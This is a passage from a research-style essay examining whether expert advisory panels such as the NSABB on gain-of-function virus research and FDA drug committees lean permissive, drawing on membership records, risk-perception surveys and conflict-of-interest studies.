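| Research on other microbes | 1 | 2 |
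| Public health and health policy | 3 | 3 |
| Risk analysis and decision science | 2 | 2 |
| Law and bioethics | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 10 |

Some members fit more than one row. Donald Burke, for instance, was a dean of public health who also directed a vaccine research center. But under any reasonable sorting, virus researchers made up no more than half of either committee, and their share fell from five of 12 members to two of ten.

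The virus researchers on the 2014 committee had taken different positions on restrictions. Ralph Baric had opposed the pause on coronavirus work, while Webster had helped with the article that defended withholding the flu papers. Neither was on the committee in 2016. Its two new members included Barry Bloom, a tuberculosis researcher and former dean at Harvard who had signed the Cambridge Working Group statement.

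The symposia probably had a small effect on the NSABB's advice. After the second one, the board's working group added a recommendation that an outside advisory body, open to the public, keep checking how the government's oversight policies were working. That change favored more scrutiny, but the symposia made no recommendations of their own, so they aren't evidence for or against a permissive lean.

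### Extra review for a small subset, May 2016

Just over half of the board that took up the White House's question was new. The NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2014) list 25 people as present or absent at the October 2014 meeting, 13 of them incoming members. At least five of the 25 had worked mainly on viruses. Two had law degrees, one was a nurse, and nearly all the others had doctorates in science, medicine or veterinary medicine.

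The agenda for that meeting was more balanced than the one Osterholm had complained about. Paul Duprex, a virologist at Boston University, opened the session on benefits and risks by defending the research. Marc Lipsitch then argued against it, and a bioethicist discussed how to make decisions when the risks are uncertain. This time Denison and Baric complained, from the other side, that no coronavirus specialist had taken part.

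The board worked on the question for 19 months and adopted its report on 24 May 2016. Its best-known finding was that "only a small subset" of gain-of-function research carried risks that could justify additional oversight. That subset was work likely to produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. Proposals for such work would need an extra review by people from several disciplines.

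Several other findings pointed toward stricter rules. According to the NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016), the board concluded that existing oversight did not cover all the research of concern. It wanted the government to consider covering privately funded work and to collect data on laboratory accidents. It also accepted that some studies should not go ahead because their benefits could not justify the risks. But the working group decided against naming studies to ban, preferring principles that reviewers could apply to any proposal. It thought research of concern could generally get funding if reviewers considered it properly and scientists did it safely.

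The pause had initially stopped 18 NIH projects, and the scientists who ran them wanted to resume. Many other scientists found the draft recommendations acceptable. The American Association of Immunologists (2016), which represented more than 7,700 scientists, told the board it was "largely in favor" of them, though it had some concerns.

The board's advice was looser than the pause it was meant to replace, and much looser than the permanent ban Steven Salzberg had asked for. But it was stricter than the rules before 2014 and than what the founders of Scientists for Science wanted, since at least one of them had denied that a risk-benefit assessment was necessary.

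The phrase "small subset" is also poor evidence of leniency, because many critics agreed that the subset was small. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and has long argued for tighter oversight, told Greenfieldboyce in 2023 that only a very small part of infectious-disease research has the potential for very high risk. The argument in 2016 was over which research belonged in that part and what to do with it.

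The board had very different estimates of how dangerous that work was. At the October 2014 meeting, Lipsitch estimated a chance of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 that a year of flu gain-of-function research in one laboratory would start a pandemic, and said that extra precautions would lower the figure. Gryphon Scientific's estimates imply about 1 in 1.7 million for modified bird flu, so Lipsitch's range is roughly 170 to 1,700 times higher. A board that believed him might have concluded that even a few laboratories were too many. The summary records no vote or dispute over whom to believe.

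Three people from Gryphon, speaking for themselves, criticized the draft. Rocco Casagrande thought it did not fit well with the firm's findings on the relative risk of one kind of experiment. Corey Meyer asked whether the definition could exclude two kinds of research that she thought added little danger. Ryan Ritterson said that many scientists had stopped work during the pause because they could not tell whether it applied to them.

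Later events are the best evidence that the 2016 definition was too narrow. Very few projects had received the extra review by January 2023, when the NSABB itself, whose members were by then almost all new, said the definition was too narrow.

### Wider oversight, January 2023

NIH asked the board in February 2022 to review the existing rules, and the board debated its draft advice on 27 January 2023. According to the roster in the NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2023), four of the 13 voting members held or had held posts in the study of disease-causing microbes: Mark Denison, Christina Egan, Jacqueline Fletcher and Dennis Metzger. Egan was absent, so three of the 12 who took part had this background. The other voting members included an ethicist, a vaccine consultant, a former White House biodefense adviser and a safety manager at a biotechnology company.

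The board recommended much wider oversight than its predecessor had. Its new definition could cover a pathogen that was only moderately transmissible or only moderately virulent, as long as it was likely to pose a severe threat to public health or national security. The board also wanted to:

- end the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work, with a fast review for urgent cases
- extend the separate rules on research open to misuse from 15 listed agents to every human, animal and plant pathogen, for the same seven kinds of experiment
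- apply the rules to research in the United States whoever paid for it, and to work abroad that the US government funds
- tell the public more about how officials decide which projects to fund.

Many virologists objected, and 156 of them warned in their statement that cumbersome rules could leave people more vulnerable to future outbreaks (Zimmer and Mueller 2023). Nine people spoke in the public comments, and the four virologists among them (Kari Debbink, Jeremy Kamil, Seema Lakdawala and Felicia Goodrum) all urged caution. Lakdawala said that ending the exemption for surveillance would slow the tracking of bird flu, and Debbink wanted working scientists to help write any changes.

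The field was divided, though. The American Society for Microbiology had welcomed the draft a week earlier in *ASM Commends NSABB's Proposed Biosecurity Oversight Framework* (2023). Biosecurity specialists also disagreed with one another. Inglesby supported the recommendations at the meeting, and his Center for Health Security commended parts of the draft in a letter, *Response to the NSABB Document* (2023). But Gigi Gronvall, a senior scientist there, said the scope was too broad and would slow or stop necessary work.

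The members then voted unanimously to accept the report with changes. Denison, whose own research could come under the wider rules, voted in favor, though he had said in the discussion that the draft might be too broad and that it confused vaccine research and surveillance with gain-of-function work. The minutes record a reminder about conflicts of interest but no recusals.

Any lean toward the field shows in the details of the recommendations. Metzger wanted the report to emphasize that researchers take the first step in deciding whether their work needs review. Parker and Rachel Levinson agreed, reasoning that researchers know their experiments best, and this emphasis became one of the two main changes before the vote. Alex John London, the ethicist, worried about giving institutions so much of the responsibility when an accident could harm people far away. The board also advised against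 extending the review to computer modeling and similar work for now, but asked for continued attention to the risks.

A rule that covers more research but relies on researchers to report it could be strict or lenient in practice, depending on how honestly and consistently they report it. Metzger himself noted that biosafety committees varied widely in how closely they examined research at their institutions. The board wanted clear federal guidance for these committees and a federal office dedicated to helping them.

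NIH sent the final report to the health secretary in March 2023, according to its *Statement on the Final Report of the National Science Advisory Board* (2023). The Biden administration announced a stricter policy in May 2024, and the funding bans of July 2026 went further than any NSABB report.

### Which decisions fit the claim

The March 2012 advice best fits the claim that the board leans permissive, because the board chose the most open option available and the researchers got what they wanted. But the board's membership explains this decision less well than the others. The December 2011 and January 2023 advice doesn't fit the claim, because both times the board unanimously recommended restricting the field more than many researchers in it wanted. The May 2016 advice was permissive compared with a ban or a long pause, but not compared with the system that existed before 2014.

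Four decisions are too few to settle the matter, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose that an even-handed panel would issue a permissive finding half the time and that a leaning panel would do so 80% of the time. These rates are invented. If *k* of *n* findings are permissive, the record is this many times as likely to come from the even-handed panel as from the leaning one:

$$\frac{0.5^{n}}{0.8^{k}\,(1-0.8)^{n-k}}$$

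The answer depends heavily on how one counts:

| How the findings are counted | Permissive findings | Times as likely from the even-handed panel |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 counts as strict | 1 of 4 | 9.8 |
| 2016 counts as permissive | 2 of 4 | 2.4 |
| 2016 counts as permissive, and the two papers of March 2012 count separately | 3 of 5 | 1.5 |

So the same history is either fairly strong evidence against a lean or almost no evidence. Even these figures overstate the strength of the evidence, because the formula treats the findings as independent. The same board gave the advice in 2011 and 2012, and the members in 2016 and 2023 knew what earlier boards had said.

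The make-up of the panels also varied too little to show how it affects their advice. Virologists were a minority on every panel, but the field had a majority each time if it includes everyone in laboratory life science, research management and biosafety. Under either definition, there is no contrasting panel to compare. The 2023 board had few specialists in dangerous pathogens and gave the strictest advice on oversight, which critics could cite in their favor. But it also met after a pandemic that had killed millions of people, when any board might have been stricter.

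Apart from the Geneva meeting, which differed in many ways, no second panel considered these questions, so there is little to compare the board's advice with. The published votes don't help much either. Three of the board's four reports were unanimous, at least in their main advice, and the 2012 findings give a vote of 12 to 6 without showing how each member voted.

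## Whether experts rate their own field's hazards lower

Critics assume that people who work with a hazard consider it less dangerous than other informed people do. The NSABB's record cannot test this because there is no second panel to compare it with, but a survey can, by asking people inside and outside a field the same question. If the assumption is wrong, a lean toward permissive rules would need another cause, such as a higher opinion of the benefits.

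### Toxicologists and the companies that employ them

Toxicologists study how substances harm living things, and many work for companies that make those substances. *Intuitive Toxicology* (Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) compared 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology with 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. The two groups differed most over dose. Toxicologists hold that almost anything is poisonous in a large enough amount and harmless in a small enough one, while many residents treated chemicals as either safe or dangerous. Fewer than half of the residents recognized that exposure to a cancer-causing chemical does not make a person likely to get cancer.

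The toxicologists also disagreed among themselves, partly according to who employed them. The researchers asked whether, if a study finds that a chemical causes cancer in animals, "we can be reasonably sure" that it will cause cancer in humans. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, repeated the question in Canada and Britain with Malmfors and other colleagues. *Intuitive Toxicology II* reports replies from 150 Canadian toxicologists, and *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (1996) reports replies from 312 British ones. Both surveys also asked whether an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's.

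| Toxicologists who agreed | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in animals means cancer in humans: United States | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| Cancer in animals means cancer in humans: Canada | 42% | 58% | 56% |
| Cancer in animals means cancer in humans: Britain | 30% | 39% | 35% |
| Animal reactions predict human ones: Canada | 68% | 72% | 68% |
| Animal reactions predict human ones: Britain | 52% | 37% | 50% |

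The American gap is wide. The gap between industry and university toxicologists is 16 points in Canada and 10 in Britain. With so few respondents, chance alone would produce gaps that wide more than one time in ten. The three surveys point the same way, which is more convincing than any one result, although fewer than four in ten toxicologists replied in Canada or Britain.

In Canada, industry toxicologists trusted animal tests in general about as much as other toxicologists did, and in Britain they trusted them more than academics did. But they lost confidence when a test found cancer. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic reported the same pattern in a shorter account of the American survey (Neil is Kraus's later name). People with a stake in chemicals might well trust a method until it gives an unwelcome result.

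Another explanation is technical. In the British survey, 86% of all respondents thought that animal cancer studies exaggerate the risk to humans because very high doses cause damage that low doses don't. People who test products for a living may know this best. British government toxicologists, who have no product to sell, also became more doubtful when a study found cancer, and their agreement fell from 50% to 35%.

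The British toxicologists also rated 29 hazards. For six of them, those in universities were over 15 percentage points more likely than those in industry to see a moderate or high risk: prescription drugs, nonprescription drugs, chemical pollution at work, nuclear reactors, alcohol and suntanning. Employers' interests might explain the gaps on drugs and workplace chemicals, but they don't obviously explain the gap on suntanning. People who go into industry may worry less about risks in general.

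The balance of men and women could explain only a little of the gap between university and industry respondents. Women rated 27 of the 29 hazards higher than men did, and they made up 38% of the university respondents but only 23% of those in industry. Even if women were 30 points more likely than men to call suntanning risky, the different mix would account for only about five points of the gap (30 × 0.15). Slovic and his coauthors warned that the groups also differed in their work. Academics did more research and had less experience of risk assessment, while industry toxicologists did more testing. They thought that employer effects were real but that their data could not show the causes.

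### Nuclear waste

Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues (1991), in *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, surveyed scientists and several kinds of outsider in Colorado and New Mexico, two states with large federal nuclear sites. The scientists belonged to the American Association for the Advancement of Science and worked in physics, biology, geology, chemistry, medicine or engineering. Respondents rated each stage of handling nuclear waste from "no risk" to "extreme risk". The table gives the share of each group who saw "a lot of" or "extreme" risk.

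| Group | Respondents | Transporting waste | Permanent storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Club members (environmentalists) | 947 | 71% | 69% |
| General public | 1,098 | 65% | 56% |
| Business association members | 821 | 37% | 35% |
| State legislators | 98 | 27% | 27% |
| Scientists | 1,011 | 28% | 25% |

Scientists saw far less risk than the public, as the critics would predict. But state legislators gave almost the same ratings as the scientists, and business people's ratings were close, though few of either group can have had scientific training in the subject. So a low rating is not a reliable sign of expertise. It isn't a reliable sign of a professional stake either, since a biologist or doctor in the sample would usually gain nothing from a waste site.

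Measuring the effect of a scientist's field requires comparing disciplines, as *Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) does for apparently the same 1,011 scientists and engineers. Life scientists saw greater risks in nuclear energy and waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. They also wanted stricter environmental management and strongly opposed imposing risks on people who had not consented. Whatever their discipline, scientists at universities or in state and local government saw more risk than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organizations or for private research laboratories.

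Both results complicate comparisons between "the field" and outsiders, because nuclear waste belongs to more than one field. An engineer knows how a storage cask might fail, and a radiation biologist knows what the leak would do to people. A panel of engineers would probably start with lower estimates of the risk than a panel of biologists, and both could fairly be called expert. People appointing a panel on bird flu face a similar choice between scientists who alter viruses and those who study how epidemics spread.

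Sandia National Laboratories, which works on nuclear weapons, paid for the 1991 survey, so it has an interest in the results. But the survey found that federal scientists see less risk than university scientists do, which is not flattering to a federal laboratory.

### From a low rating to a loose rule

Someone can think a hazard is small and still want a strict rule in case they are wrong. Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2006), in *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards*, tested this for cancer risk from low doses of radiation. They surveyed 872 scientists and engineers at four US national laboratories and 865 members of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticized nuclear programs. All had a master's degree or a doctorate.

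Respondents chose among three models. In the *threshold* model, radiation does little harm below a certain dose. In the *linear* model, harm rises in proportion to dose, starting from the smallest exposure. In the *supralinear* model, small doses do more harm than the linear model predicts. The researchers asked which model was most likely to be correct, and then which one officials should assume when setting safety standards.

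The laboratory staff held the more benign view of the hazard, with 70% choosing the threshold model as most likely, against 48% of the advocacy group's members. For setting standards, however, laboratory staff most often chose the linear model (43%), while 36% of the advocacy group's members chose the linear model and 36% the supralinear one. About half of each group, 53% of the laboratory staff and 50% of the advocates, wanted standards stricter than their own beliefs implied. Fewer than 1% wanted looser ones.

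This weakens the critics' case by showing that scientists who see less danger do not always recommend looser rules. The groups still differ, though, because the laboratory scientists started from a more relaxed position and moved about as often as the others. The answers also came from a questionnaire, and Barke and colleagues noted that scientists might stick more closely to the evidence in a real advisory post. If so, more of them might recommend the threshold model.

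Barke and his coauthors also found that scientists who preferred to leave technical decisions to experts were less likely to choose a stricter standard than their beliefs implied. If these scientists are also keener to serve on expert panels, the panels would be less cautious than the profession. This is only a possibility, because the scientists in this study were not choosing whether to join a panel.

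In 1997 Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the same question, the effects of low-dose radiation. Critics of nuclear power complained that the Academy's nominees to the review committee favored relaxing the standards, and the Academy made a few changes to the membership. In 2005 the committee reported that the evidence for the linear model had grown stronger, contrary to what the critics had feared and to what most of the surveyed laboratory scientists believed.

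### Whether the experts are more accurate

An expert's lower rating of a hazard is a fault only if it understates the hazard. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts with the public. They found little evidence that experts judge risks differently or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and the later ones did not separate expertise from other factors associated with risk ratings, such as age, sex and education.

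In the Canadian survey, members of the public were more likely than toxicologists to call a hazard a "high risk" for 36 of 38 items. But 77% of the toxicologists were men and 71% had a doctorate or a medical degree, and men and educated people tend to rate risks lower whatever their job. Kraus and her coauthors found that Americans with a college education answered only slightly more like toxicologists than those without one, so education probably doesn't explain the whole gap on chemicals. A fair comparison would match each toxicologist with an outsider of the same age, sex and education.

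Accuracy is harder to test because the true size of the hazards must be known. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments*, found only one earlier test, in which 15 experts estimated yearly deaths from various causes more accurately than members of the public. They then tested university students and insurance underwriters, whose job is to price the risk of death. Both groups ranked lethal events by likelihood quite well. Wright and colleagues questioned the assumption that professional risk assessors judge the size of risks better than lay people.

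Underwriters can learn from thousands of past deaths, so their estimates should be more likely to be accurate than a virologist's estimate of the risk of a laboratory pandemic. Slovic argued in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* that ideology and values influence scientists' views of risk too, "particularly when they are working at the limits of their expertise". If so, experts should be most trustworthy about frequent, measured events and least trustworthy about the rare disasters that matter most to the NSABB.

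### Specialists who see more danger

The results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, go against the critics' premise that experts rate their own field's hazards lower. The participants were 80 specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and disease, and 89 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions about short-term events. They estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2100. A catastrophe was defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist's estimate was 20% and the median superforecaster's was 9%.

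Specialists and superforecasters differed most over AI. Rose Hadshar and the institute reported that AI specialists gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction, while superforecasters gave 2.1% and 0.4%.

However, these specialists were not a random sample of their fields. The institute recruited partly through organizations that work on threats to human survival. About 42% of the specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which gives such threats a high priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The tournament seems to have attracted many specialists who study AI because it might be dangerous, a different group from those who build it. Half of the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so those who finished were probably unusually interested in the subject.

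Bridget Williams, writing with the institute, described the part of the tournament on disease. Its 14 specialists included eight graduate students and four policy researchers. Six worked on health security, and the others on subjects such as technology policy, computational biology and forecasting epidemics. None was listed as specializing in virology or laboratory biosafety, so the group is a poor stand-in for the people who would serve on a bird-flu panel. The seven specialists who completed the final survey put the risk of human extinction from pathogens by 2100 at about 1%, more than 80 times the superforecasters' 0.012%. Yet the two groups gave fairly similar estimates for specific causes, including escapes from laboratories. Williams suggested that one or both groups had not connected their overall fears with their estimates of particular events, or that the specialists had other causes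 in mind.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, did not materially move either side. If the specialists simply knew more, sharing what they knew should have narrowed the gap. Karger and colleagues thought a better explanation was that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon.

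Some shorter-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of 172, on which specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. But specialists were less accurate on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50.

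Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did, both where progress was fast and where it was slow. People who believe their technology will become powerful may rate it as more dangerous for that reason. Participants' accuracy on the short-term questions was almost unrelated to how worried they were about 2100, so these results don't show whose long-term estimates are better.

### AI specialists and the public

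Surveys about attitudes to AI found the opposite pattern from the tournament. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) compared US specialists with 5,410 adults whom the Pew Research Center surveyed in August 2024. Of the specialists, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. And 15% of the specialists were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 51% of the public.

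People can be both hopeful about a technology and afraid of it, so this does not necessarily support the critics' premise, though it appears to. Someone could expect 20 good years and still agree with the tournament's specialists that there is a 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100. The two groups of specialists were also drawn from different sources, and Pew could not weight its sample to match the profession because nobody knows exactly who belongs to it.

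Pew Research Center (2025) found that the specialists, though optimistic about AI, wanted more personal control over it and worried that regulation would fall short, as the public did. The radiation scientists also wanted restraints on a technology they thought well of.

### Knowledge, stake or self-selection

Field members may rate a hazard lower than outsiders do because they know more about it, because they have something to lose, or because people who worry less are more likely to enter the field. Toxicologists' understanding of dose clearly accounts for some of their disagreement with the public. The difference over suntanning looks more like self-selection, and so do the high estimates from specialists who came to the tournament through groups concerned with extinction. Employers' interests might explain why industry toxicologists doubted findings of cancer, but the surveys compared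 different people at one time, so they can't separate the effect of the job from the effect of who takes it.

A better study would ask biology students to rate laboratory hazards before they choose a specialty, then ask them again ten years later, including those who left the field. Any difference at the start between students who went on to different specialties would be self-selection. To separate the effect of knowledge from that of having a stake in the work, researchers could compare scientists who narrowly won a grant to study dangerous pathogens with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups would have similar training, but only the winners' careers would depend on the work.

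In an invented example, students heading for pathogen research rate the danger at 5 out of 10 and their classmates rate it at 6. Ten years later the classmates still rate it at 6, the scientists who missed out on a grant rate it at 4, and those who won one rate it at 3. Of the three-point gap between the grant winners and the classmates, one point was there at the start, one came with training, and one came with the grant.

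Winning a grant would not be purely a stake, because it also brings years of laboratory work, which could teach the winners something real about the hazard or merely make it familiar. A blind test would help here. Slovic and his coauthors gave British and Canadian toxicologists results from animal studies of a real chemical, bromoethane, but called it "Chemical B". Reactions to the data still varied widely, and only eight of the 312 British respondents agreed with an official US panel on all four studies. But their general attitude to risk had a correlation of only 0.14 with whether they thought the chemical caused cancer in humans, which accounts for about 2% of the variation.

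To test whether virologists rate their own field's hazards lower, researchers could give them all the same accident records, telling half that the records came from laboratories like their own and the other half that they came from a different kind. If the first half found the records less alarming, greater knowledge would be an unlikely reason, since both halves would have the same training and the same facts. But the first half might have good reason to think their own laboratories handle accidents better, so the researchers would also need to ask for predictions that inspectors could check, such as how many infections such laboratories will report the following year.

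## Whether ties and specialty change votes

Even if virologists rate their own field's hazards lower than outsiders do, critics of panels like the NSABB must also show that members' interests change what panels recommend. The best evidence comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether to approve particular drugs, and meeting transcripts record members' votes and their declared ties to drug companies.

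Researchers usually summarize such records with a *relative risk*, which is the share of members with a tie who vote for a drug divided by the share of members without a tie who do. A relative risk of 1 means the two groups vote for the drug at the same rate. The *95% confidence interval* is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, so when it includes 1, chance alone could plausibly explain the difference.

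### Drug advisers and company money

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined the 221 meetings that the FDA's drug committees held from 2001 to 2004. Peter Lurie was then at Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over how little the agency's advisers disclosed. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voting participant declared a financial conflict of interest, but members recused themselves only about 1% of the time.

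Only 76 of the 221 meetings had a yes-or-no vote on a particular drug that the researchers could use. Recounting those votes without the people with conflicts never changed the majority. The Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* reported that none of the results at the 221 meetings would have changed, and that the FDA's supporters took this as proof that its policies worked. But a recount could change the result only where someone with a conflict had voted, which happened at 43 meetings.

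The recount made the margin less favorable to the drug at 31 of those 43 meetings and more favorable at eight. Some of this apparent lean toward the drug among members with conflicts is arithmetic. If a panel votes 12 to 0 for a drug and three of the 12 have conflicts, leaving them out cuts the margin from 12 to nine, although they voted like everyone else. Up to half of the votes were unanimously in favor.

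A better test compares members who judged the same drug at the same meeting and leaves out the unanimous votes. Few meetings qualified:

| Member's tie | Meetings compared | Relative risk of voting for the drug | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the company that makes the drug | 11 | 0.74 | 0.39 to 1.39 |
| To a competitor | 18 | 1.20 | 1.12 to 1.28 |
| To either | 23 | 1.10 | 1.03 to 1.17 |

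Members with ties to a competitor were the ones who favored the drug, which is odd because a new drug usually hurts its rivals. Lurie and colleagues suggested three explanations. There may have been too few meetings to detect an effect of ties to the maker. The FDA may have screened out the people with the strongest ties to the maker. Or members with any company tie may tend to be friendlier to the industry. If the last explanation is right, a member who gave up a consulting fee would probably go on voting the same way.

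Lurie and colleagues thought even a 10% lean was serious, and pointed out that courts dismiss jurors merely for reading newspaper coverage of a trial. But a lean of that size would rarely change a result if only a few members had it. In a hypothetical committee of 13, about the usual size in the study, ten members have no ties and each votes yes with probability 0.60. The other three have ties and each votes yes with probability 0.66, which is 10% higher. If the members vote independently, the chance of a majority for the drug is 80%, compared with 77% if no members had ties. If all 13 had the same lean, the chance would be 89%.

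The recount could leave every result unchanged even if members with ties did lean one way, because they were usually a minority. On a panel drawn mostly from the field it judges, members with a stake would be the majority.

Members with ties have also decided the outcome of a vote. In 2005, FDA advisers considered the risks of three painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% among those without conflicts. Without the votes of members with ties, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. The meeting fell outside the period that Lurie and colleagues studied, and they would have excluded it anyway because the FDA did not class it as product-specific.

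Excluding experts with conflicts can also leave a committee without relevant expertise. No cardiologist took part when advisers discussed the heart risks of muraglitazar, a diabetes drug, in part because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict. Lurie and colleagues still thought the FDA could avoid most conflicts with effort, since seven of the 16 committees kept the share of declared conflicts at or below 20%.

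At least 37% of the people who spoke in the public part of the meetings had a conflict of interest, a higher rate than among the committee members. Companies had flown in some of these speakers. Kanter and Mankowitz noted in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (2026) that the FDA has paid less attention to the ties of the patient and consumer representatives on its committees than to those of the scientists.

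### One company or several

Genevieve Pham-Kanter, a health policy researcher who later studied the vaccine advisers whom Kennedy dismissed, analyzed far more votes in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), which covers 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. She reported *odds ratios*, which compare the odds of a yes vote (the number of yes votes for each no vote) for members with a tie to the odds for members without one. An odds ratio is larger than the matching relative risk when yes votes are common, so the last column below converts each one to a relative risk, assuming that 60% of members without ties vote yes.

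| Member's ties | Odds ratio | Chance of a gap this large if ties made no difference | Share voting yes, if 60% of others do |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the drug's maker only | 1.49 | 3% | 69% |
| To the maker and its competitors | 1.16 | 48% | 64% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the maker only | 4.97 | 0.5% | 88% |

Members with ties to one company leaned toward it, but members with ties to several did not clearly lean either way. Those who had taken honoraria (speaking or consulting fees) from both the maker and its competitors were less likely to favor the drug than members with no ties, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016). Opposing interests may cancel out, or the experts every company wants to hire may be the most knowledgeable and have the most independent reputations.

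The advisory-board result is the largest and the hardest to interpret. A company would naturally invite people who already think well of its drug, so a board member's yes vote could reflect an opinion that came before the money. Pham-Kanter's data can't separate that opinion from any influence of the money.

Other studies of the FDA's committees have found less evidence that ties affect votes. A study that the FDA commissioned from Eastern Research Group (2009), also mentioned in the Milbank release, found no statistically significant relationship between members' ties and their votes. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) describes a later analysis that found conflicts had little practical effect on vote outcomes. This finding is compatible with Pham-Kanter's result, because individual members' votes can be biased without changing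 the majority.

Virologists who vote on rules for virology are more like the members with one tie, because their interests mostly point the same way.

Officials may also be more permissive than their advisers. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* compared committee votes from 2010 to 2021 with the FDA's later decisions. The FDA usually followed the advice. When it did not, it was more likely than the advisers to favor approval, and it seldom reconvened them before approving a drug they had voted against. It also consulted committees less often as the period went on.

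### The pooled evidence

Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020), in *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, searched for all studies comparing recommendations made with and without conflicts of interest, and found 21. The studies covered FDA committees, clinical guidelines (advice that medical bodies issue to doctors), opinion pieces such as editorials, and narrative reviews, which summarize research without a systematic search. A relative risk above 1 means that people with financial conflicts recommended a drug or device more often than people without them.

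| What the researchers compared | Amount of data | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual votes on advisory committees | 17,816 votes | 1.14 | 1.07 to 1.21 |
| Advisory committee recommendations | 629 reports | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Clinical guidelines | 86 guidelines | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 reviews | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 pieces | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
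| All four kinds of document together | 13 studies | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

All the estimates are above 1, but the intervals for all four kinds of document include 1. Only the intervals for individual votes and for the combined estimate exclude 1, and the researchers had not planned the combined analysis in advance. For committees, they calculated that about eight meetings with a conflicted member would produce one more favorable recommendation than eight meetings without one.

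The main weakness of this evidence is that 15 of the 21 studies compared documents that differed in other ways, such as guidelines for different drugs or different patients. A company with a promising drug may hire many of the leading specialists, and promising drugs are approved more often. Ties and approvals would then occur together even if the ties had not changed any adviser's judgment. Studies that compare members of one committee voting on one drug avoid this problem and point to a lean of similar size.

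Other features of the data could make the lean look smaller than it is. Eleven of the studies relied only on what people disclosed, so some members with hidden ties counted as having none. The one study that used only committee reports from 2008 onward found a weaker link than the others, which the researchers thought might be because the FDA had tightened its rules that year. Documents were no more favorable when most of their authors had conflicts than when only a minority did, though the data for that comparison were thin. A difference would have been stronger evidence of influence.

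In *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, a group of guideline specialists wrote that the extent to which conflicts influence recommendations "remains uncertain", citing the interval for guidelines. *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports*, the version of the review for Cochrane, a network that summarizes medical evidence, nevertheless advised doctors and patients to rely mainly on documents by authors without financial conflicts. That advice is sensible when such documents exist and readers lose little by choosing them, even if the bias is uncertain.

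Twenty of the 21 studies looked only at money, and this imbalance is old. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a chapter on the FDA's committees, treated members' "intellectual bias" as a separate concern from their finances, but it focused most on financial conflicts because the head of the FDA had asked for that.

### Radiologists and breast screening

Nejstgaard and colleagues found one study of specialty, which covered 12 guidelines published between 2005 and 2011 on mammograms for healthy women in their forties. Radiologists read mammograms, so a recommendation to screen every woman means more work for their specialty.

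| Panel that wrote the guideline | Recommended routine screening | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Included a radiologist | 5 | 0 |
| No radiologist | 3 | 4 |

All five panels with a radiologist recommended routine screening, compared with three of the seven without one. Nejstgaard and colleagues estimated the relative risk at 2.10, with a confidence interval from 0.92 to 4.77, which is wide because there were only 12 guidelines. If the five panels had been picked at random from the 12, there would have been about a 7% chance that all five recommended screening.

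Primary care doctors made up 38% of the authors on panels that recommended routine screening and 90% on panels that did not. Guidelines were also more likely to favor routine screening if the lead author had recently published more on diagnosing and treating breast disease.

Radiologists' stake in screening is the closest match in medicine to a virologist's professional stake, but the match is imperfect because the radiologists' interest is partly financial. Nejstgaard and colleagues noted that radiologists often earn part of their income from screening. Industry payments don't seem to explain why some guidelines recommend more screening than others. Yee, in *Do payouts influence mammography guidelines?*, reported a study that found such payments equally rare among guideline authors who favored less screening and those who favored more.

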